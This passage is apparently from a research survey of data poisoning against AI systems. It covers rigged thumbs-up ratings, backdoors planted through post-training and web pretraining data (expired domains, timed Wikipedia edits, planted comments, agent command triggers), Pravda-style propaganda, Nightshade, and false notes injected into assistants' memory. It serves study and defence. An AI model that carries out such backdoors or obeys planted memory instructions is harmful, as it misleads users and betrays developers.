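Attackers also use reports and ratings to harm others. In 2017, users of 4chan, the message board behind the flood of abuse at Tay, left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Apple and Google app stores. Bursztein also describes attackers who gave fake endorsements to innocent people's content, either to cover their own tracks or to get Google to punish its owners for cheating. Penalising whoever benefits from fake ratings can therefore help attackers harm innocent people. Bursztein advises services to assume that "any feedback mechanism will be weaponized"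 and to check reports against other evidence before acting on them.

### How ratings change a chatbot

Many chatbots show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer, and developers can use the saved ratings for preference tuning. One method that works with single ratings is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO. For each rated answer it calculates the loss

loss = 1 − σ(fβ(r − z))

where f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The quantity r compares the model with its earlier self. It is the logarithm of the probability the model now gives the answer, divided by the probability it gave before tuning. It starts at 0 and grows as the answer becomes more likely. The baseline z measures how far the model has drifted in general, β sets how sharply the loss responds, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

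With β at 0.1 and z at 0, every answer starts with a loss of 0.5. If an answer with a thumbs-up becomes ten times as likely, r is about 2.3 and the loss falls to 0.44. For an answer with a thumbs-down, the same change raises the loss to 0.56. Training lowers the loss, so it makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so even honest ratings can reinforce the wrong answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that people tend to praise a chatbot for meeting requests it should have refused.

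Another common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), calculates r for the preferred and rejected answers in each pair and trains the model to widen the gap between the two values.

### LLM Hypnosis

Developers have had reasons to think this kind of training fairly safe. One person's ratings should have little effect among everyone else's, and much research describes preference tuning as changing a model's tone and caution more than its knowledge. Users also can't write the answers they rate, so they can't directly supply a false statement for the model to learn. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested these assumptions with an attacker who can choose only prompts and ratings.

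Such an attacker has to get the model to produce the falsehood. Hillel and colleagues worded their prompts so that the model would give either a true statement or a false one, more or less at random, and the simulated attacker approved the false one and rejected the true one. The prompts had to produce both because the attacker can't approve a false statement the model never gives, and a model that always gives it has little left to learn from approval. Among models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 gave the false statement 47% of the time and Zephyr 68%. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time, but the researchers used GPT-5 only in this step and did not train it on the results.

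For the main experiment, they tuned Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 200 were planted examples about an animal that does not exist, and the other 1,800 came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions about the animal, without the manipulative wording, each offering one true and one false statement. The model chose the false statement 5% of the time before tuning and 51% afterwards, or 65% when the planted prompts had also included the question itself. Its scores on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60%.

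Hillel and colleagues repeated the experiment with invented financial news, such as a sudden crash in share prices. The model chose the false headline 81% of the time, up from 34%. When they varied the amount of ordinary data, 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time. They suggest that ordinary ratings are mostly about other subjects and so do little to cancel the planted ones. If they are right, this is the same problem as in the example of the rarely listed certificate.

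The starting rate of 34% makes the result harder to interpret. Hillel and colleagues consider that it hindered the attack, because the model was already erratic. It could equally have helped, since a model whose answers about the news are inconsistent may be easy to influence.

In a third test, the planted ratings favoured code that skips a security check. Without that check, a program can't confirm that it has reached the genuine website, and someone on the network may intercept the data. After tuning, the model chose the insecure code in 53% of multiple-choice tests and wrote it for 60% of open-ended requests.

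### Where the attack failed

A multiple-choice question lists the false claim among its options, which makes it a much easier test for the attacker than an ordinary conversation. When Hillel and colleagues asked what the animal was without listing options, the attack mostly failed. They tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 items, with 10% to 40% of them planted, and the model reverted to its original answers. False news did no better. The model gave false answers only in a preliminary run with 10,000 items, half of them planted, and then only 16% of the time.

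Hillel and colleagues expect that still more planted ratings would close the gap. But 5,000 false ratings produced only a 16% success rate, and one user is unlikely to supply half of a popular chatbot's feedback. Preference tuning itself doesn't seem to cause the gap either. When the researchers let the attacker write the training items directly, the model gave the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice tests and 93% of open-ended answers. More likely, a user who needs an odd prompt to get the model to state the falsehood mostly teaches it what to say after odd prompts.

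Insecure code was the exception. The model had presumably seen both safe and unsafe versions many times in pretraining, so the ratings only had to change which one it preferred. Hillel and colleagues likewise suspect that strengthening something a model already does is easier than introducing a new concept. This makes the code result more worrying than the imaginary animal result, although the animal is the paper's main example.

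The tuning method also seems to matter. With DPO and the same 10% of planted data, Hillel and colleagues report figures of 11% for the false choice in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers. It is unclear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase over the original model. They call the effect comparable to KTO's, but on either reading it is much smaller than 51% or 65%. The results support the weaker conclusion that the attack works to some degree with both methods.

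The researchers also assembled all the ratings themselves. They tuned small models in runs that took less than an hour, on data that no company had filtered. The strongest current chatbots are far larger and go through much longer post-training, and these experiments can't show whether those differences would make the attack easier or harder.

### What companies disclose about their filters

How well the attack would work on a commercial chatbot depends largely on what its developer does with ratings before training. Hillel and colleagues say they told the major providers about the problem but could not evaluate any private safeguards the companies may have. Cursor tests each new version before release, but those tests would catch a planted preference only if someone had thought to look for it.

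X is unusually open about its filters. It publishes the code for Community Notes, along with the ratings after a delay of 48 hours. This let Selvam and colleagues test the system on real data and propose a fix, but an attacker could use the same files to work out the standing of each account and note. Google has described its filters in more general terms. Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data and comparing each new filter with the previous one on the same messages, but does not say which of these steps Gmail took.

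A limit on each user's ratings would directly address the attack in LLM Hypnosis, because 200 ratings from one account are easy to cap. Spreading those ratings across 200 accounts would be harder to catch, but it would also cost more. According to X's figures, accounts make up nearly the whole cost of an attack.

### Poison at several stages of post-training

Someone who can edit the training data has more power over a model than a user who can only click a thumbs-up button. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr studied attacks by the paid annotators who compare a model's answers. They showed that corrupted comparisons could create a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests whenever a prompt contained a specific trigger.

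Post-training usually has more than one stage, and each can use data from a different source. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when attackers poison several stages. They used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The first stage trained each model on 24,500 examples of good answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. The attacker added a trigger phrase to some of those requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. Corrupting 90 of the refusals (2%) was enough to make the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

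Preference tuning on clean data then brought that rate down to nearly zero. The later experiments suggest that some of the backdoor remained, although a developer who tested the model at this point would reasonably conclude that it had gone. Sanderson and colleagues also corrupted the preference data, by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some comparisons that contained the trigger. In one model tuned with DPO, corrupting 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the comparisons made the trigger work every time. Corrupting only the comparisons, at 1.5%, made it work 93% of the time, while corrupting only the refusals, at up to 4%, never made it work.

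Sanderson and colleagues present the first two cases as different ways of using the same 1.5% budget. The comparison is loose, because the percentages refer to different datasets and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples. It still shows that a very small amount of poisoned data at the first stage can make a later attack more effective.

The interaction was stronger with another form of preference tuning, in which developers first train a separate reward model to predict people's preferences and then tune the chatbot to score well on it. Corrupting 5% of the comparisons or poisoning the first stage had almost no effect alone, but doing both restored the backdoor in all but the smallest model. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion" because each attack looks negligible when tested alone. The name fits the reward-model results better than the DPO results, since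 corrupting 2% of the comparisons was enough by itself with DPO.

The order of the stages also mattered. A round of DPO on clean data between the first stage and the reward model suppressed the original backdoor so thoroughly that corrupted comparisons could no longer reactivate it. A backdoor planted during the DPO stage itself survived much better. When two attackers used different triggers and one prompt contained both triggers, the backdoor from the later stage dominated.

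All these attackers could edit the datasets, and the comparisons they corrupted had to contain the right trigger. A chatbot user who types a trigger and rates the answer might supply some of the same data, but Sanderson and colleagues did not test whether ordinary ratings could revive a suppressed backdoor.

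## Planted text in web training data

Almost anyone can try to poison a language model's pretraining data, because developers copy the text from billions of public web pages, whereas poisoning its post-training takes a user account or access to a company's files. Many of these web pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases about two billion pages every month.

Text planted on a web page can drop out or lose its effect at any of several steps before the public uses a model. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, first has to reach the page. An extraction program then strips out menus and code and keeps the text. Filters discard text that is too short, too repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. The rest is used in pretraining, and post-training then changes the model again.

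Planted text can enter or miss training data by accident. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, an Atlantic Council research group that tracks influence campaigns, looked for text from Glassbridge. Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public relations firms that spreads state media under other names. Its websites load their articles with a script that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts, so its copies of the sites lacked the articles. The firms' paid press releases did not depend on scripts, and a large model from Meta could complete one of them almost word for word.

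### Expired domains and timed edits

Most early researchers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, and studied what damage would follow. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) instead describes two ways an outsider could get material into a particular dataset.

One way to plant data uses expired domains. Large collections of captioned images are often too big or too legally risky to hand out as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. Some of the domains will have lapsed by then, and anyone can buy one and put a different image at the old address. The buyer can't change the caption, because it is stored in the list.

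In 2023 an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets, by buying expired domains for no more than $60 a year. This amounts to about 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already expired. Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests that arrived. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

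The researchers then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, about one in every 400,000, and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image in the intended way 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack, and found only a domain speculator showing advertisements. Buying domains matters less for text from Common Crawl, which is distributed as finished files, because a purchase doesn't change copies already made.

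The other route is through Wikipedia, which asks developers not to crawl the live site and offers them a snapshot twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if a bad edit is on the page when the snapshot program copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently. The program works through the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour.

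A malicious edit to Wikipedia is most likely to end up in a snapshot if it is made just before the article is copied, because editors have less time to revert it. Carlini and colleagues calculated from 18 months of editing records that about a third of reversions took more than an hour. Taking into account the errors in their predictions of when each article would be copied, they estimated that an attacker with the best timing could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia.

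That figure assumes one timed edit to every article, which Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would prevent, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. If an attacker targeted only a handful of articles, about one edit in 15 would get through. The estimate is cautious in other ways, since it uses pessimistic assumptions about the attacker's timing and allows only one attempt per article. Of 35 Wikipedias in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves. They warned the maintainers, and six of the ten datasets now publish hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal a swapped image.

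### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to state the amount of poison an attacker needs as a share of the training data. Larger models looked safer by this measure because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to plant a huge number of pages to reach the same share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Halder and colleagues cited that paper's evidence on backdoors as an exception to their own results.

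The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each training set. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

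Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred tokens of gibberish. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They treated a perplexity increase of 50 as a clear sign of damage.

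With 100 planted documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250 or 500, it worked at every size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the planted share was more than 20 times smaller.

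Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution. Another reason may be that when a trigger phrase appears nowhere else, extra clean text can't correct what the model has learned about it. In the hiring example, if no clean application had listed the certificate, the planted ones would have been the only evidence about it, whether the file held a thousand applications or a million. The formula for small poison rates breaks down in such cases because the clean loss has almost no curvature in the direction the planted examples push the model.

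Souly and colleagues suspect that 100 documents were too few because a model needs a certain number of successive updates on planted examples before it learns the behaviour. In a smaller experiment, they resumed the training of a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of planted examples the model had seen largely determined how well the attack worked. The model needed more planted examples when many of them were packed into the same update.

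In post-training, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The study leaves open whether 250 web pages could corrupt every chatbot. Its largest model is far smaller than today's leading ones, and writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers carried out the work with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, acknowledges that more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, have proved harder to plant. The models trained from scratch also never went through post-training. When Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching model further on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly,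 at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text.

Anthropic also doubts that the number of documents was ever the attacker's main difficulty, since the hard part is getting any page into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

### From a comment box to the training data

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public collection of training text. The rest of the web is harder to target, because an attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will keep. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for an attacker who posts automated comments on other people's websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

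P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extracted) × P(page passes filters)

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced real comments in saved copies of these pages with planted ones and ran a standard extraction program, which kept 71.9% of them. For the third, they applied the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules about length, repetition and the like let through 28.8% of the pages, a check for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality score let through 47.1% of what remained, or 5.5% overall. The result is

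0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the data, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. This is less work than it sounds, because most of those pages have no comments and a program can skip them. The attacker would have to post on only about 6,300. The filters did little to single out the planted text, since pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time.

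The estimate leaves out some obstacles. Graf and colleagues edited saved pages and posted only on their own test sites, so their planted comments never had to get past a real site's spam filter or moderators. They also used a single set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

The figure of 250 is also less reliable here because Souly and colleagues' planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the planted comments averaged about 38 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 items of that length would create a backdoor.

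The comment's content also matters, because some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues planted, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims written in ordinary language. Advertisements are another way to place text on someone else's page, but they load through scripts, like the Glassbridge articles, so their text was missing from the saved pages.

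### What remains after post-training

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted comments that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, for various reasons. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's company 52.5% of the time. With a poison rate of 0.1%, the figure was 71.5%. After Graf and colleagues post-trained both models on the same clean examples of good answers, the gap shrank from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6. With so few test sentences, the remaining gap may be little more than noise. For the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the gap shrank less, from 18.6 points to 7.4.

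With the poison rate cut to 0.001%, the rise was still 11.2 points before post-training and 2.3 points after it. Even this rate requires about 10,000 surviving comments of 50 tokens each, because the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens. The most natural-looking comments, which didn't label the question and answer, had no measurable effect on this model after post-training.

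All this suggests that ordinary post-training removes most of the harm, and more of it in larger models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) found close to the opposite. The study tested whether text planted in pretraining data could make an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a user's computer, run a command of the attacker's choice.

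The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was planted. Each model then went through three stages of clean post-training: examples of good answers, preference tuning, and practice on tasks with automatic scoring. In some versions, the trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. In others, the trigger was a type of ordinary text that could turn up in a user's own request.

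The backdoor survived, and with the ordinary trigger, the largest agent, which had 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With the rare string, the largest model produced the command for 10.5% of requests. The poisoned models almost never produced it without a trigger, and they did as well as clean models on tests of general ability.

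These percentages count a request as a success for the attacker if the command appeared at least once in 32 tries. A request that triggered the command on only 8% of tries would count as a success 93% of the time. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent has many users and an attacker needs to succeed only once. The measure is reasonable for judging the danger, but it makes the figures hard to compare with those from other studies.

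The amount of planted text was also very large, about 500,000 documents at the 0.1% rate. When Hu and colleagues reduced it to 2,500 documents, with the rare string as the trigger, the command appeared for 1.4% of requests, compared with 20.0% in the corresponding run at the full rate. They did only one run at each of the lower rates and never tried the more effective ordinary trigger with so few documents. The study therefore shows that a harmful backdoor can persist through post-training, but it doesn't show that 250 pages are enough to create one.

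The trigger probably explains why post-training erased one kind of poison and not the other. A preference for Boeing affects answers to ordinary questions, so general training in how to answer may weaken it. Clean post-training data seldom or never contains the trigger, so nothing in it teaches the model to respond differently to it. Neither team tested this explanation.

The form of the planted text also mattered. Fake transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger had little lasting effect, succeeding 3.2% of the time in the largest model. Ordinary documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact produced the 92.7% success rate. Hu and colleagues think that post-training overwrites behavior learned by imitation more easily than a claim learned as fact. This makes defense harder, because a filter can search for transcripts far more easily than for false statements in normal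 prose.

The backdoor was also easy to miss when checking only the pretrained models, which had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It emerged during the first stage of post-training.

### The Pravda network

The best-known real campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites unconnected with the newspaper of that name. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites in several languages. According to The Decoder, the network published about 3.6 million articles that year, although one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Because the articles had so few readers, researchers suspected that they were meant for machines. The people who named this tactic "LLM grooming" make their case in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt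 AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

There is other evidence that Russian organisations have had this aim. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. One was for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, along with monthly edits to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. Such a plan is evidence only of intent, and the agency had an interest in making its work sound effective.

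How often chatbots repeat the network's stories is much less certain. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those answers used the links to support a falsehood.

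Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that flagged a story as disinformation. Their own study was small, since 416 answers to 13 questions provide less evidence than answers to 416 different questions would. Still, all 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow questions that closely matched stories on the network's sites, and none came from the three questions about well-known claims that major news outlets had already debunked.

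Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' answers resulted from data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and not from grooming. The two explanations can overlap, because someone who invents a story that no one else covers both creates a void and fills it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids on purpose. Their results count against the broader claim that the volume of Pravda articles has shifted chatbots' answers on every subject.

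Later audits also suggest that the results depend largely on the choice of questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard on 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects with little mainstream coverage, and two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. Because that figure includes contested claims as well as false ones, it isn't directly comparable with the others, but the contrast fits the idea of data voids.

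### Training data or live search

These audits mostly concern what chatbots find when they search the web. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote of the network infiltrating "retrieved data". A chatbot that reads a Pravda page while preparing an answer has not learned from it in the sense used here, and its developer can end the problem by blocking the site. If the same page has influenced the model's parameters, blocking the site does not remove that influence.

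Pravda pages have reached the archives from which developers take training data. DFRLab found 37 English-language pages from the network in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of the archive, though far more than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study. Their result doesn't apply here, because their trigger appeared nowhere in the clean data, while thousands of other pages discuss the war in Ukraine. The risk is probably greater for an invented event that only Pravda sites describe.

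DFRLab goes further and claims that the pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses", but its tests couldn't show this. The researchers gave a large model from Meta the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could supply the rest. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles.

The researchers could test older propaganda, and the results were mixed. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times. It had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from a website belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but the model reproduced none of the text the researchers tried. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have been trained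 on them without memorising them. Even when a model can complete an article from its first line, its answer to a user's question about the story may still describe it as false.

Some developers now remove such material themselves. The team behind *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, before training.

There is better evidence that ordinary state media affects models through training. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, traced this influence through six studies, including searches of public training data, pretraining experiments and audits of commercial models. According to NPR's summary, models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

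The effect may be largest in languages with few other sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found 118 million state media articles in public web data, where they made up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text. Governments have long published such articles for human readers, so finding the articles in training data doesn't show that anyone tried to manipulate a model.

### Nightshade and Poison Fountain

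Some people plant data to protest against the way AI companies collect it. Nightshade, a free tool that Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, lets artists alter their pictures before posting them. The changes are hard for a person to notice, but a model that trains on enough of the pictures learns to connect a word with the wrong kind of image. In the researchers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for a chosen word. The attack exploits how few training images relate to any one word, even in a collection of hundreds of millions. The experiments don't show how many altered pictures would get past a company's filters, or whether Nightshade has damaged any commercial model.

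Poison Fountain, an anonymous campaign that became public in January 2026, asks website owners to help feed AI crawlers code containing subtle errors, with the aim of damaging the models that train on it. Because the code is on sites whose owners cooperate, it doesn't have to get past a moderator, but it still has to survive extraction and filtering. It has no trigger to distinguish it from the vast amount of working code on the web, so the figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to whether the campaign will work. A consistent error in a rarely used programming library would compete with fewer correct examples than scattered mistakes in common code would.

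## False memories planted in AI assistants

A false statement in an assistant's persistent memory can affect the next conversation, while text planted in pretraining data has no effect until a developer releases a new model.

### How an assistant writes and reads notes

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe memory as two procedures. One runs at the end of each session:

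M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

Here M_{t−1} is the store of notes before session t, and τ_t is the record of the session: the user's request, whatever the assistant read, the actions it took and its reply. U is the procedure that turns this record into notes. The other procedure, ρ, runs before the next session and picks out notes that seem relevant to the new request, x_{t+1}:

c_{t+1} = ρ(M_t, x_{t+1})

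The model then reads the selected notes, c_{t+1}, together with the request. Attackers can plant false memories through τ_t, because it contains web pages and emails as well as the user's words.

Products write and read notes in different ways. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four occasions on which an assistant writes a note: when it follows an instruction in some text to do so, when it follows a standing instruction to keep anything useful, when it compresses a long conversation, and when it saves the steps of a finished task for reuse. To read notes, some systems load all of them into every conversation, while others search for those closest in meaning to the request.

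Microsoft gives an example of how a false note can enter such a system and affect its answers. A company's finance chief reading a blog post clicks a button labelled "Summarize with AI". The button is a link that opens an AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember Relecloud, a fictitious company, as the best cloud provider for large businesses. The assistant writes the summary and saves the note. Weeks later, the finance chief asks it to compare cloud providers. The search finds the note because its subject matches the question, and the model treats it as the user's belief. The assistant strongly recommends Relecloud, and the company signs a contract worth millions.

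A note in an AI assistant's memory may no longer show that it began as an advertisement. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how summarising can turn a web page's instruction into what looks like the user's own habit. Notes can also become misleading without an attacker. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined two agents' memories for proposals that the user had never accepted. Of the proposals the agents had stored, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed facts.

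### Promotional notes from real companies

The Relecloud example is invented, but real companies use such buttons. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that its researchers had reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found over 50 different prompts that tried to plant promotional notes in the assistants' memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries. These were ordinary businesses, not criminal groups, and included health and financial services and one security vendor. Most of the prompts Microsoft quotes asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, and the most aggressive ones inserted whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

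This is good evidence that companies are trying to influence assistants' memories, but it gives almost no indication of whether they succeed. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the notes, or whether anyone received a different recommendation. It acknowledges that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours people had reported earlier.

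The count is also a poor guide to how common the practice is. It covers links in email, although the buttons are mostly on websites. The search queries that Microsoft published for other security teams match words such as "remember" and "trusted", so they would miss a link that planted a false fact without using such words.

### Storing, retrieving and acting

A false note changes an answer only if the assistant stores it, retrieves it in a later session and then acts on it. The most alarming figures in this research usually measure only how often false notes are stored.

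Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each step separately on six models. They used 700 pairs of a document and a false note, with documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. The note was meant to change what the assistant said in 500 pairs, for example by making it favour a brand, and what it did with its tools in the other 200. The attack's single reusable wording came from an automated search in which one language model proposed versions and another criticised those that failed.

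GPT-5.5 stored the notes about what to say 99.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored them 64.2% of the time. For the notes about using tools, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. The rates depended heavily on the attack's wording. With a simpler attack, a fake user review added to the document, GPT-5.5 stored 4.2% of the notes about what to say and Sonnet stored none. Having a separate program write the notes after seeing only the user's request and the model's reply lowered GPT-5.5's rate from 99.8% to 75.0% and Sonnet's from 64.2% to 13.6%.

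Whether the system retrieved a note depended mostly on the subject of the later conversation. It retrieved the note 90% to 98% of the time when the conversation was related, compared with 3% to 18% when it was unrelated. Models didn't always follow a relevant note once the system had retrieved it. For notes about what to say, the share they followed ranged from 42% for GPT-5.4 to 85% for DeepSeek V4, with GPT-5.5 at 54%.

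For GPT-5.5, multiplying the three rates for related conversations gives

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

so the attack changes about half of these conversations. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran the whole sequence from start to finish, they got 41% to 74% across the six models. In unrelated conversations the figure was never above 1%. The Relecloud note would be harmless until the finance chief asked about cloud services.

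The researchers also tried the attack by hand on live chat websites, where ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false note in 24 of 25 attempts. This shows that the attack can work on real products, but not how often it would work, because the researchers tried only attacks that had already succeeded in the main experiment.

### How ordinary use changes the odds

Most of what people ask their assistants has nothing to do with any particular false memory. Yang and colleagues came closer to this situation by having agents work through 155 sequences of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and messages. They planted an instruction in one item the agent read, then counted how many later tasks it affected. In the main tests, all the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna but used five different memory systems.

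In sequences that stayed within one field of work, four of the five systems stored the instruction in at least about 98% of runs, and the fifth in 61%. The systems then retrieved it in 33% to 90% of later tasks, and the agents carried it out in 8% to 21%. After the researchers refined the wording through repeated trials against each system, the agents carried it out in 9% to 46%. The same model can therefore be much safer with one memory system than with another.

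Dash and colleagues tried to plant instructions in the memory of two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, that ran on the same model. OpenClaw stored 34% of the planted instructions and later followed 17% of those it had stored. Hermes stored 67% and later followed 65% of those. Hermes saves notes more freely and loads them automatically at the start of each session, both of which are useful to an honest user. OpenClaw retrieves notes only when the model runs a memory search.

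Genuine notes offer some protection by competing with the false one. Yang and colleagues gave the agents about 50 ordinary conversations to remember before starting sequences of tasks that mixed several fields of work. Four systems still stored the planted instruction more than 95% of the time, but it affected only 0% to 5.3% of later tasks. Even a low rate adds up over many tasks, and in the worst-affected system, 45% of the sequences included at least one task in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

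Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, retested an earlier attack under more realistic conditions and found an even larger effect. Their agent answers questions about hospital records and shares one memory among staff, so a user can mislead a colleague by planting a note that instructs the agent to look up a different patient's record. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six genuine notes already stored, two of them about the patient in question, success fell to 6.67% and 0%.

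The drop is striking, but the test used only one pair of patients, one question and two small, fairly old models. When the agent retrieved ten notes at a time instead of three, the attack succeeded 38% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. The paper's "injection" rate also seems to combine storing with retrieving, which makes it hard to tell at which step the attack failed. The system ranked notes by how few character changes would turn them into the question. The planted notes contained a second patient's number, so they matched less well than the genuine ones.

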